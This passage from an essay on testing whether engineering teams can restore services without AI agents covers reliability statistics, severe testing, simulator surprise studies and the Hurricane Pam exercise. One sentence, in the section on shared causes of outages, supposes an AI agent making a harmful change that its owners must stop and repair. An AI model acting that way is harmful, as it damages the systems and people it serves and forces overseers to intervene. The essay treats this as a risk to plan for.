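The hopeful evidence comes mostly from tasks that were short or repetitive, or that people had just seen the AI do. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault in a large system is none of these, and is more like the tasks that pilots and programmers did badly. This is a reason to expect some skill loss among responders, but it isn't enough to estimate how much.

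A company that lets a skill go may also find that decision hard to reverse. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models eroded skill as a burden that people face when they stop using AI rather than when they adopt it, and that grows the longer they have used it. The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured how fast the burden grows for engineers. But if the model is roughly right, a company should decide which skills to abandon while it still employs people who have them.

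## How much does one successful drill show about reliability?

The payments firm's engineers restored card payments in 47 minutes without their agents. This proves that those four people could fix that fault on that Tuesday. Before the drill, the firm couldn't rule out that the task was impossible without agents, for instance because only an agent's account could change the faulty setting. But the firm can't infer from one success how many of its next hundred similar incidents people would fix in time.

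### Mechanisms and people

Some mechanisms that a manual fallback relies on either always work or never work, so one success shows that they will work until something changes. For example, a break-glass credential that opens the database today will open it tomorrow unless somebody changes the password, the permissions or the database. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) describes the same extreme case for software, in which a program is either perfect or fails every time, so one successful run shows that it is perfect.

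Few mechanisms are quite that simple. A credential may work for one engineer but not another, or from the office but not from home. The firm therefore has to try each combination it plans to rely on, though each try takes only a minute or so.

The same engineer might think of the right cause after five minutes one day and after 40 the next, and a colleague might never think of it. One successful drill is a single sample from a wide range of possible results, and it gives almost no idea how wide that range is.

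The payments drill was enough to establish that the firm's search box will fail in every outage of its AI model until somebody rebuilds it. But it gave only one measurement of how long the engineers take to write a log query. They took 15 minutes, and next time they could take 5 or 40.

### Response reliability and failure modes

Emergency planners worked on this problem before AI agents existed. In *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness*, a RAND Corporation paper, Jackson (2008) criticized officials for judging preparedness "in the rear view mirror", from how past disasters had gone, and proposed measuring response reliability instead. In *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, Jackson and McKay (2011) define response reliability as how likely responders and their equipment are to provide a stated amount of help when a future incident needs it.

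The level is essential to the definition. A town might be almost certain to feed 200 evacuees but unlikely to feed 1,000. Similarly, the payments team might be 95% reliable at restoring payments within two hours but only 50% reliable within half an hour, so "our manual fallback is reliable" means little without a time limit.

Jackson and McKay borrow a method from engineering to estimate response reliability. Analysts map the parts of the response and list the observable ways each part can break down, called failure modes. They then estimate how likely each failure mode is and how much it would reduce the response's capability. The causes fall into four classes: planning and organisation, equipment and technology, staff shortages and human error, and outside events. *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations* (Jackson, Faith and Willis, 2010)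 applies this method to two cases, one about delivering medical treatment within a time limit and the other about a chlorine gas release.

Jackson and McKay give the example of an area that plans to feed 1,000 evacuees for a week. If aid organisations coordinate badly, it might feed only 900, and if several things go wrong at once, perhaps 600. Analysts can simulate many incidents with random failures and plot the probability of reaching each level.

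A single drill can miss a problem that affects many incidents. The payments firm's engineers took 47 minutes in total, with 9 to find the runbook, 15 to write the query and 23 for the repair itself. Suppose the work takes 20 minutes longer whenever one particular engineer is away, which happens in a quarter of incidents. Those incidents would take 67 minutes and the rest 47, so the firm's reliability at 60 minutes would be 75%. A drill with everyone present would pass comfortably and show no sign of the problem.

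Jackson and McKay write that one exercise is "essentially one observation of a system". Failures happen by chance, so a moderately likely failure will appear in some responses and not in others. They prefer to estimate reliability from a programme of exercises, together with real incidents.

### Failures that the organisers cause

The organisers of the payments drill switched off the agents and broke the setting themselves. Jackson and McKay point out that when a script forces a failure, you can't infer from it how often that failure happens. To learn how often AI providers go down or how often somebody changes that setting by mistake, the firm has to use the providers' outage records and its own incident history.

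How people cope with a forced failure is still informative. If the team adapts and the service recovers on time, that is some evidence that the same failure would do less harm in a real incident. If the team can't adapt, the organisers learn how much harm to expect. The organisers also know when the failure is coming, so they can have evaluators ready to record what follows.

The organisers forced the agent outage, but the broken search box was a real and unplanned consequence of it. In the drill's report, the firm should therefore separate scripted failures from unplanned ones, because the unplanned failures are the better guide to what will go wrong in a real outage.

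Jackson and McKay warn about two other ways to misread a drill. If the scenario excludes a failure mode, the absence of that failure is a result of the design and isn't evidence about the team. If the scenario demands more than the team planned to handle, the overload may cause failures that wouldn't occur in a smaller incident. Drilling the loss of every engineer and tool at once may work well for finding weak points, but it gives a poor estimate of how an ordinary outage would go.

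### The numbers for one pass

We can calculate how much one pass shows if we generously assume that each drill is comparable to the incidents the firm cares about, that the results are independent, and that the team's probability of success, p, stays the same.

The classical method rejects values of p that would make the observed result too unlikely, conventionally less than 5%. The chance of passing one drill is p itself, so a single pass rules out only values below 5%, which is the one-sided 95% lower bound. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence only that its team succeeds at least one time in 20.

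*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in a bound means that, if the system were worse than the bound, a test would have had at most a 5% chance of going this well. This is different from a 95% probability that the system is better than the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor starts with a belief about the system, known as a prior, and updates it with Bayes' theorem.

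The simplest prior treats every value of p, the chance of passing a drill, as equally likely from 0 to 1. After a pass, Bayes' theorem weights each value by p, which gives a probability density of 2p, where the 2 makes the total probability equal 1. The expected value of p is the integral of 2p² from 0 to 1, or 2/3, and the chance that p is above 90% is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. After a failure, the density is 2(1 − p), and the chance that p is above 90% is 0.1² = 1%.

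| | Before the drill | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected probability of success | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Chance that it exceeds 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Chance that it exceeds 90% | 10% | 19% | 1% |

In the last row, a pass nearly doubles the chance that the team is excellent, while a failure divides it by ten. A failure shifts the estimate more because excellent teams rarely fail, while many mediocre teams pass.

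A team needs many more drills to show high reliability from drills alone. If its true success rate were 90%, its chance of passing n drills in a row would be 0.9 to the power n, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. The other rows use the same calculation, and the last column assumes two full drills a year, as AWS suggests.

| Reliability shown at 95% confidence | Drills needed, with no failures | Years at two a year |
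|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 14.5 |
| 95% | 59 | 29.5 |
| 99% | 299 | 149.5 |

A single failure raises the first figure from 29 drills to 46. Starting from the uniform prior and asking for a 95% probability saves only one drill in each row. In 14 years the firm would have replaced most of its software and many of its engineers, so the assumption that p stays the same would have failed long before the drills were complete.

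But the firm may not need 99% reliability. If its API is available 99.5% of the time, independent outages would coincide with the start of only about one incident in 200. A manual fallback that works two times in three would then leave about one incident in 600 that neither agents nor people fix in time, and one that works nine times in ten would leave about one in 2,000. Many firms could accept that. The rate would be higher if one failure caused both the incident and the agent outage, and these estimates don't apply during a six-week withdrawal, when people have to handle every incident. A firm should decide which of these situations it is preparing for before it decides how reliable the fallback has to be.

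### Why difficulty matters

A pass is stronger evidence of readiness when an unprepared team would probably have failed, a difference the calculations so far ignore. Suppose 100 companies have a ready team and 100 have an unready one, and ready teams pass the drill 95% of the time. If the drill is easy, unready teams pass 70% of the time, so 95 ready teams and 70 unready ones pass. A company that knows only that it passed then has a 95 in 165 chance of having a ready team, or 58%. If the drill is hard enough that only 20% of unready teams pass, the chance is 95 in 115, or 83%.

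The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the team is ready, divided by its probability if the team is not. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.36 in the easy drill and 4.75 in the hard one. Multiplying the starting odds that the team is ready by this ratio gives the new odds. A company that was 80% sure its team was ready would be 84% sure after a pass in the easy drill and 95% sure after a pass in the hard one.

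| Drill | Ready teams that pass | Unready teams that pass | Chance of being ready after a pass | Chance of being ready after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Hard | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| Brutal | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

All three rows start from even odds that the team is ready. The brutal drill is too difficult to be useful. Passing it is slightly better evidence of readiness than passing the hard drill, but most ready teams fail it, so the company learns very little from the usual result. The best drill is one that ready teams nearly always pass and unready teams nearly always fail.

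Nobody knows these percentages for a real drill, but organisers can roughly estimate them by giving the same fault to people who ought to struggle, such as new engineers who have never worked without agents. If the newcomers repair it in 50 minutes, the drill is easy, and the experienced team's 47 minutes are much weaker evidence of reliability.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo explains in *Severe Testing* (2025) why an easy pass is poor evidence. On her account, data support a claim only if the two agree and there was a high probability that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. A test is severe if it meets the second condition. An easy drill that 70% of unready teams pass has only a 30% chance of exposing an unready team, compared with 80% for the hard drill.

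In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo distinguishes how well a claim has been tested from how probable it is. Suppose a company whose engineers worked without AI until last month passes an easy drill. It can probably respond without AI, but the drill is very little evidence of that. If its managers rely on the pass as evidence, they will be misled a few years later, when most of those engineers have left and the team passes the same drill again.

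Mayo also criticises tests that compare only two possibilities. Suppose somebody sees one white swan and compares the claim that 90% of swans are white with the claim that all swans are black. The first claim looks overwhelmingly well supported because the swan refutes the second, even though one white swan does almost nothing to rule out the possibility that only 30% or 60% of swans are white.

The calculation with ready and unready teams has the same weakness, because it leaves out every other kind of team. A third team might handle this particular fault well because it rehearsed it last month, but be helpless with any other. If such teams pass the hard drill 90% of the time and all three kinds are equally common, a pass raises the chance that a team is ready from 33% to only 46%, and the chance that it merely rehearsed to 44%. The drill was a severe test for unready teams, but it hardly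 distinguished ready teams from rehearsed ones. A drill with an unfamiliar fault would do that.

A pass is also weaker evidence when drills are reported selectively. An unready team with a 20% chance of passing the hard drill has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If a supplier runs five drills and announces only the one that went well, customers who think it ran just one will give the result far too much weight.

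Mayo disagrees with many Bayesians, including the two philosophers of science and the psychologist whom the 2025 article answers. They hold that once the data are in, only the probability of those data under each hypothesis matters, not what else the test might have produced. Mayo objects that this ignores how people selected the result. The dispute makes no difference to a single drill that a company planned and reported openly, because on either view a pass is stronger evidence when unready teams rarely pass. For the supplier with five drills, a careful Bayesian could calculate the probability of the announcement rather than of the pass, and reach a conclusion similar to Mayo's. Both approaches require knowing about the other four drills, so companies should register each drill before it starts and keep the results of the ones that went badly.

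### What 47 minutes add to a bare pass

The payments firm beat its limit by 13 minutes, so it has more reason to be confident than if it had finished in 59 minutes. How much more depends on how widely repair times vary from one incident to the next, which a single drill can't measure.

For a rough estimate of how much this matters, suppose the times for comparable repairs follow a bell curve and the firm had no idea of its team's average beforehand. Both the 47-minute drill and the next incident could be faster or slower than that average, so the difference between them has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) √2 times that of a single repair. The next repair meets the limit if it takes no more than 13 minutes longer than the drill.

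| Standard deviation of repair times | Chance of meeting 60 minutes next time, after 47 minutes | The same, after 59 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 97% | 56% |
| 10 minutes | 82% | 53% |
| 25 minutes | 64% | 51% |

If repair times are very consistent, the 13 minutes are strong evidence of reliability. If they vary as much as difficult repairs plausibly do, the team has not much better than a three in five chance of succeeding next time. The bell curve probably also overstates the team's chances, since a few repairs usually take far longer than the rest. The firm could choose the right row by checking how much its repair times varied before it had agents.

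If the engineers had also needed five minutes to work out that the agents were down, the margin would have shrunk to 8 minutes and the figure in the middle row would have fallen from 82% to 71%.

The breakdown of the 47 minutes is more useful than the margin by which the team passed. Two problems, the search box and the missing query, took up 24 of those minutes. Another problem as big as the missing query would have brought the total to 62 minutes. A report that gave only the result would leave out these warnings. If both repairs work perfectly, the same incident should take 23 minutes, but the firm would need to run the drill again to confirm that.

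Jackson and McKay suggest comparing an exercise's measured performance with what the planners assumed, partly because the gap can reveal failures that nobody wrote down. If the firm had planned on 25 minutes and its evaluators had noted only the 15 minutes spent on the query, 7 minutes of the gap would remain unexplained, and someone who looked into them would trace them to the search box.

### Starting from prior knowledge

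The firm knows its engineers, has read its runbooks and has tested its logins, so a manager could fairly object that a uniform prior ignores most of what the firm knows. Strigini, Bishop, Zhao and their colleagues have spent years on a similar problem in nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars, where nobody can run enough tests to show the required safety from the results alone.

Their method is called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify one. In the conservative version, an assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as being 80% sure that the failure rate is below some figure. Many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result after the evidence arrives, so the result doesn't depend on details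 the assessor made up.

One successful drill is strong evidence that a simple mechanism will work again. Strigini and Povyakalo let the assessor state a probability, P, that the software contains no relevant faults and so can never fail. After one success, the probability that the next use succeeds is at least 2√P/(1 + √P). An engineer who was 50% sure that an emergency login was sound could, after one successful login, be at least about 83% sure that it would work next time.

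In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculated how sure an assessor must be at the start.

| Future uses for each past success | Starting belief needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An engineer who was 92% sure of the login and had used it ten times without trouble could be 95% confident that the next 50 uses would all work. In the bottom row, nearly all of the final confidence was there at the start. Bishop and colleagues write that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air".

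P is the probability that the thing being tested can never fail. Any team of engineers can fail, so for a team P is zero, and so is the guaranteed confidence. One pass plus good prior knowledge can therefore justify high confidence in a login, but this method can't justify high confidence in a team's diagnosis.

Zhao and colleagues have a version that allows for systems that sometimes fail. The assessor states how sure they are that the system meets a demanding goal, and the method calculates how sure they can be, after testing, that it meets a more modest requirement. Their example starts from a RAND Corporation calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles,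 while one who was 10% sure would need 476 million.

The same formula works for drills. Suppose the firm has some confidence that its team succeeds at least 95% of the time, and wants to be 95% sure that the team succeeds at least 90% of the time.

| Belief before any drill | Guaranteed belief after one pass | Passes needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.5% | 14 |
| 80% | 80.9% | 29 |
| 50% | 51.4% | 55 |
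| 10% | 10.5% | 96 |

The manager is right that prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of drills needed. A firm with good reason to be 90% sure needs 14, about half as many as it would need if it relied on drills alone. But its confidence comes mostly from the prior knowledge, and one pass adds less than a percentage point. A firm that reaches 80% confidence by reading its own runbooks and then announces that a drill has confirmed it is overstating what the drill showed.

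One successful drill is weak evidence that a team succeeds at least 90% of the time, because a team just below that threshold would pass almost as often as one that succeeds 95% of the time. In Mayo's terms, no single drill can test the claim severely.

A successful drill gives more support to some other claims. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) combine the risk if an assessor's claim is right with the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the firm is 80% sure that its team fails at most 5% of the time, and certain that even a bad team would fail no more than half the time. The chance of failing the next incident is then at most 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. Passing one drill lowers this limit to about 10%, because it makes it less likely that the team is bad. The drill is therefore fairly useful for showing that a team isn't terrible, even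 though it is almost no help in showing that the team succeeds more than 90% of the time.

An assessor therefore has to choose the claim before calculating anything. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior which is cautious for one question can be dangerously optimistic for another. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) show that with a uniform prior, a program needs 4,602 runs without failure to support a 99% chance that the next 46 will succeed. With a more cautious prior that matches the uniform one on three broad ranges of failure rate, it needs 46,861.

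### When the prior knowledge is wrong

Ten of the 14 percentage points above come from the one-in-five chance that the firm has misjudged its team. If that chance stayed the same, training the team until the firm could claim a 1% failure rate instead of 5% would lower the total only to about 11%. Halving the chance of misjudgment while the claim stayed at 5% would lower it to 9.5%. Bishop and colleagues found the same pattern at much higher levels of safety. In their example, an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, but it might fail once in a thousand if the assessor is wrong. The risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed rate.

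At a workshop in June 2025, Strigini (2025) illustrated the point with invented figures for newly certified airliners. If 90% of new models have at most a one in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a one in 100 chance, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight.

Such doubt is reasonable even about carefully checked systems. Bishop and colleagues give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where experts' safety assessments were badly wrong. In an earlier paper, they note that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which its makers had developed and verified at great expense, was certain to destroy the rocket. A payments firm has usually checked its manual fallback much less thoroughly, and its managers' impressions of that fallback may date from before the agents took over, so they should be slow to claim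 90%.

### Tests of the parts

Component tests are better evidence than impressions, and they are quick to run. The firm can try 59 emergency logins in an afternoon. If all of them succeed and the tries are independent, that is enough to show 95% reliability by the table above. The firm can also have every engineer open the offline runbook and run one of its queries.

The response succeeds only if every part works. If access, instructions and repair each work 99% of the time, and engineers find the right cause in time in 80% of incidents, the response succeeds 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80 = 78% of the time. Perfecting the first three parts would raise this only to 80%. The parts a firm can easily test hundreds of times are mostly fixed mechanisms, while diagnosis is the hardest part to test and the one the firm knows least about. Component tests can therefore give the firm confidence in the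 other parts but leave the overall success rate almost as uncertain as before.

Jackson and McKay note that testing one function in isolation also misses failures that come from its links to the others. For example, the payments firm's runbook folder and its search box would each have passed a test on an ordinary day with the agents on.

The 59 logins may not be independent either. If the same server checks all of them, they partly repeat one test, as do drills that use the same four engineers and similar faults. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that, after tests with no failures, a conservative estimate of confidence can stay close to what it would be with independent tests, even if the tests may be linked. But *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when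 the other evidence is weak, further successes can lower an assessor's guaranteed confidence, because a long run of passes may mean that the tests keep repeating one another.

Old drill results are weaker evidence once the system has changed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent methods that use evidence from before a software change to support claims about the version after it, assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption has to be very secure. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, a car had driven 69 million miles without a death, which was enough to support the safety claim. Its makers then updated it. If they were 80% sure that the new version was no worse, it needed about 170 million miles of its own on the cautious calculation, compared with 19 million if they were 99% sure. A payments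 firm may have replaced two of its four engineers since the drill, or connected its runbooks to a new AI tool. It should then ask how sure it is that the change did no harm before it counts the old pass as evidence about the current team.

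## Why might a team pass the drill and fail the real event?

The estimates of what one pass is worth assumed that drills resemble the incidents a company cares about. If they don't, a long run of passes may show only that the team is good at drills. Researchers have studied this gap in flight simulators, where they can present the same emergency to pilots in both expected and unexpected forms.

### The same emergency in an unexpected form

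Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots on emergencies that airlines routinely practise. Haslbeck, Gontar and Schubert list these in *How Can Procedures and Checklists Help Pilots in Abnormal Flight Situations?* as a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies appeared as they do in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar forms.

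With 18 passes out of 18, the classical method gives 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 85%. But that figure applies only to the familiar versions, and another hundred tests of the same kind would have raised it without revealing the weakness. Geven blamed routine drills that never let pilots practise recognising an emergency in its many forms.

The payments firm could have the same weakness. Its drill began with failing card payments, which led the team straight to the right runbook. In a real incident, the same wrong setting might first show up as complaints from customers in one country, or as an unexplained fall in sales. The firm can test this with little effort by giving the same fault to new engineers and showing them only an indirect symptom at first.

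Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that Casner's team didn't report checking whether the pilots were actually surprised. They ran a more controlled experiment with 20 airline pilots, who first practised recovering from stalls and other upsets in a simulator. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once with a warning of when it would come and once without. For the surprise version, the researchers pretended the experiment had moved on to illusions of motion, and asked the pilot to rate their motion sickness just as the stall began. The order varied between pilots. On a scale from 0 to 10, pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 with the warning and 8.4 without it.

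| Recovery step | Pilots who did it correctly when expecting the stall (of 20) | When surprised (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 |
| Push the nose down before anything else | 16 | 6 |
| Push down promptly and long enough to avoid another stall warning | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim control to help keep the nose down | 9 | 3 |

On average, the pilots got 2.3 of the four steps right when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they didn't. Fourteen did worse when surprised and none did better. They had practised the procedure in the same session, so they probably hadn't forgotten it. Landman and colleagues think surprised pilots have to replace their idea of what is happening before they can use what they know. One pilot said afterwards that he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

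All 20 pilots still recovered without a dramatic loss of height. They took about two seconds longer to react when surprised, but the sickness question probably caused some of that delay. Many also missed steps when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues can't rule out that fully trained pilots would resist surprise better. So the experiment is stronger evidence that surprise disrupts a procedure than that it makes people fail altogether.

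Two seconds would make no difference to a 47-minute repair. But an engineer who starts with the wrong idea could, for example, spend half an hour on the database when the fault is in the network. The payments engineers were less likely to make that mistake because they were waiting for something to break.

### What else a drill leaves out

Drills also differ from real outages in ways that have nothing to do with surprise.

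| Feature of the drill | What it can hide | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Expired passwords and old runbooks that people fix the week before | Announce a period of several weeks instead of a date |
| The best staff on shift | What the usual night or holiday team can do | Pick names from the rota at random |
| Short duration | Tiredness, a growing backlog, handovers between shifts | Continue past a shift change |
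| Low volume | Alerts that nobody has time to read | Replay the alerts from a busy day |
| A known end time | Whether people wait for the agents or start work by hand | Don't tell players when the agents will return |
| A single fault | Confusion between two sets of symptoms, and poor choices about which to fix first | Add a second fault after the team has passed with one |
| Agents still on for other teams | Slow answers from colleagues who have also lost their agents | Switch off those teams' agents too |

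Emergency managers disagree about whether to announce drills in advance. Government Executive's *Disaster Drills* quotes William Bicknell, a former Massachusetts public health director, who argued that people who know about a test have "already bought the answer". Paul Speer, who helped evaluate two of the US government's large TOPOFF exercises, replied that nobody could practically run an exercise for 10,000 or 15,000 people without notice. Speer is probably right about exercises of that size, but a team can run a drill for four engineers without notice.

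Asking for volunteers can produce an unusually good team, even if nobody intends it. Haslbeck and colleagues saw this in an earlier simulator experiment. An airline first invited pilots to take part, then later chose others at random and required them to come. Some of those who took part had also answered the first invitation, and they were among the best rated. An organiser who asks in the team's chat channel who is free that day may get the same result.

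A drill can miss a backlog because it is too short or because alert volume is too low. Suppose 40 alerts an hour reach a team that can clear only 30 by hand. After 47 minutes, eight alerts are waiting, which looks harmless. After an eight-hour shift, 80 are waiting, and a new alert waits more than two and a half hours if people take them in order. A longer drill would reveal the backlog on a normal day, but on a quiet morning with 25 alerts an hour, none would form however long the drill lasted.

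A drill with a known end time spares engineers a difficult decision. In a real outage, the agents might return in ten minutes or six weeks, and the engineers have to decide whether to wait. If they know the drill ends at noon, they can also put off any tedious work until then.

The last row of the table is the easiest to miss because the team being tested is following the rules. For example, the payments engineers might ask the network team whether a firewall has changed, and get an answer in two minutes because the network team's agent checks. The payments team would then pass the drill by using AI through its colleagues. In a real provider outage, the network team would also lose its agent, and several other teams might be asking it for help. If the organisers can't switch off the other team's agents, they can ask that team to answer by hand or delay its answers by a realistic amount of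 time.

### When the agents and the service fail together

Testing faults and the loss of the agents in separate drills is a sensible way to start, but a team that passes both may not be able to handle both problems at once. Suppose a fault needs two engineers' full attention, and routine alerts need three engineers when the agents are off. A team of four can pass either drill, but it would need a fifth engineer if the fault and the agent outage happened together.

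An incident and the loss of AI agents can share a cause, which makes them more likely to coincide than chance alone would. The company and its AI provider may both rely on a network supplier such as Cloudflare, so one outage could disrupt both. A bad change to the company's own network could stop card payments and block the agents from reaching their model. An attacker could break in, forcing the company to shut down its agents just when it needs to search its logs. Or an agent could make a harmful change, and its owners would have to stop it and repair the damage without its help.

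Even a small share of such incidents changes the estimates a lot. Suppose that agents are unavailable by chance at the start of one incident in 200, as before, and that another 2% of incidents have a cause that also disables the agents. The team then lacks agents in about one incident in 40. If the manual fallback works two times in three, the share of incidents that neither agents nor people fix in time rises from one in 600 to one in 120.

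The true figure could be worse because the same cause may also disable the chat system, the login service or the monitoring. If people succeed in only a third of the shared-cause incidents, the overall failure rate rises to about one in 67. The 2% is invented, but a company could estimate its own figure by checking how many of its past incidents would also have cut off its agents.

The payments firm's drill combined a fault with the loss of the agents, but the organisers caused the two separately. Everything else kept working, including the chat history where the engineers found an old query. To rehearse a shared cause, the organisers could choose one supplier, list everything that depends on it, and switch it all off at once in a test environment. Google's simulated earthquake worked this way. A company can do this only for the suppliers it knows about, and the unexplained overlap between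 the AI outages of 3 September 2026 suggests there may be others.

In *Crisis exercises*, Rouse and Parker, who work on oil-spill response and emergency training, recommend running small, well-defined exercises before a large one that stresses the links between systems. They argue that a large exercise can do this only when people have already learned the basics. For a drill without AI, this means keeping the separate drills but not assuming that a team that passes two of them would also pass the combined one.

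### When the agent is wrong

Switching an agent off tests how a team responds without it. It doesn't test what happens when the agent is running but gives a wrong diagnosis, which people may not notice. A team that is excellent at working by hand could still follow that bad advice.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They worked without AI, with an AI-predicted probability of an emergency, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both. Compared with working without AI, people did 53 to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96 to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

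The AI made mistakes on some cases that people found easy without it. When its prediction was misleading, the nurses consistently rated emergencies as non-emergencies, and vice versa. Adding the notes to the prediction made little difference, even when the notes didn't support it. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) quotes Rayo as saying that the prediction, shown on screen as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". The nurses couldn't reliably tell when the AI was right, and Morey and colleagues don't think they were being lazy or had deliberately left the decision to it.

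Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found an even less favourable balance in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration in novice medical students*, a randomised trial with 111 medical students. According to the abstract listed by the Social Science Research Council, misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve them. The students' confidence also did not reliably separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

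Engineers may resist bad advice better than the participants in these two experiments did. Almost all the participants were students, and engineers can check advice by querying the live system, which the nurses couldn't do. However, Morey and colleagues warn that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. InfoQ reports that Uptime Labs has raised the same concern about incident response, citing research with the same pattern, but that is an argument by analogy rather than a measurement of engineers.

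A drill for misleading advice has to keep the agent on. The organisers introduce a fault they understand and arrange for the agent to give a believable but wrong diagnosis. They could edit its answer before the engineers see it, or choose a fault the agent has misdiagnosed before. The drill belongs in a test environment because someone may apply the wrong repair.

For other faults in the same series, the organisers should supply correct AI diagnoses, and vague ones for some. If the agent is always wrong, the engineers will quickly learn to ignore it, and the organisers won't learn whether the engineers can tell good advice from bad. Morey and colleagues recommend testing people when the AI performs well, moderately and poorly, and looking at each case separately. A comparison group should handle the same faults without AI, so that the organisers can tell whether the bad advice did harm or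 the fault was hard.

Agents can shorten the average repair while making some incidents worse. In its drill, the payments firm took 47 minutes without agents and 21 with them. Suppose a wrong diagnosis would stretch a repair to 90 minutes, and the agent is wrong one time in ten. The average with agents is then about 28 minutes, so using them is still clearly worthwhile. But every incident with a wrong diagnosis misses the 60-minute limit, and the firm would have handled it faster without the agent.

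Evaluators should therefore record when each engineer first doubted the diagnosis and what evidence raised the doubt. Afterwards, the organisers have to tell everyone which answers they altered. Otherwise the engineers may stop trusting the agent, as Bainbridge warned, and lose the 26 minutes it saves.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

When a team fails in a real event after a drill, the drill may have missed the problem, or it may have exposed the problem and nobody fixed it. Both happened with a disaster exercise in Louisiana.

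In July 2004, officials from 50 organisations spent five days in Baton Rouge responding to an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam. FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) describes a scenario with 120 mph winds, water flowing over the levees around New Orleans, more than a million evacuees and at least 500,000 destroyed buildings. Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later, and the response went badly wrong. A US House Select Committee that investigated the response found that the exercise reflected awareness at every level of government of what such a hurricane could do to New Orleans, so ignorance of the danger does not explain the failure.

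A team may pass a drill because the drill left out the hardest problems. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports Senator Susan Collins's account that the state had wanted to simulate an evacuation from a storm that broke the levees. After FEMA cut the funding, the planners left out the evacuation and chose a milder storm. Other problems did come up, but this was a tabletop exercise, so officials could promise supplies without having to deliver them. A participant recalled that conversations about ice or generators ended when someone from FEMA said that contracts were already in place. During Katrina, FEMA couldn't deliver much of what it had promised.

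Participants also knew that the exercise had left some questions open, such as how to move people out of short-term shelter in the Superdome, the New Orleans stadium. The failure came in the follow-up work, much of which FEMA cancelled for lack of money, according to a book that *Disaster Drills* cites. Collins said that one follow-up session wasn't held until July 2005, a month before Katrina, and that the planners produced no further documents in time.

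State and local officials replied that they had used ideas from the exercise and that these had reduced the harm. The most striking example is evacuation. A plan to use both sides of a highway for outbound traffic had worked poorly in the past and worked much better after Pam. But if Collins is right that the exercise left out evacuation, the improvement may be due more to other planning than to Pam.

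The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If Pam had included a delivery of ice, officials might have found that the contracts were inadequate. A better scenario would not have helped with the Superdome, because officials had already raised the question and needed somebody with the time and money to answer it. After a real incident, a company can tell which kind of failure it had by looking for the problem in its old drill reports. If the search box is still broken next year and the payments engineers can't find a runbook because of it, a more realistic drill would not help the firm.

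Britain has had both kinds too. Rouse and Parker quote a parliamentary report which found that two earlier pandemic exercises "did not squarely address" a disease like Covid-19. They also describe a government review of 24 British exercises and incidents since 2005, in which poor communication and a poor grasp of the situation recurred for more than 13 years. The exercise organisers could evidently find these problems, but finding them repeatedly didn't solve them.

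### Drills that people design to pass

Organisers often have good reasons to want the team to pass. Some exercises stay within what the team can already do and finish within eight hours, which Rouse and Parker blame on fear of losing face and a preference for good news. Michael Wermuth of RAND told Government Executive that some exercises seem "destined to ensure success". Publicity can add to the pressure because outsiders see any failure. So can cost, which rose from $3 million for the TOPOFF exercises in 2000 to $21 million in 2005.

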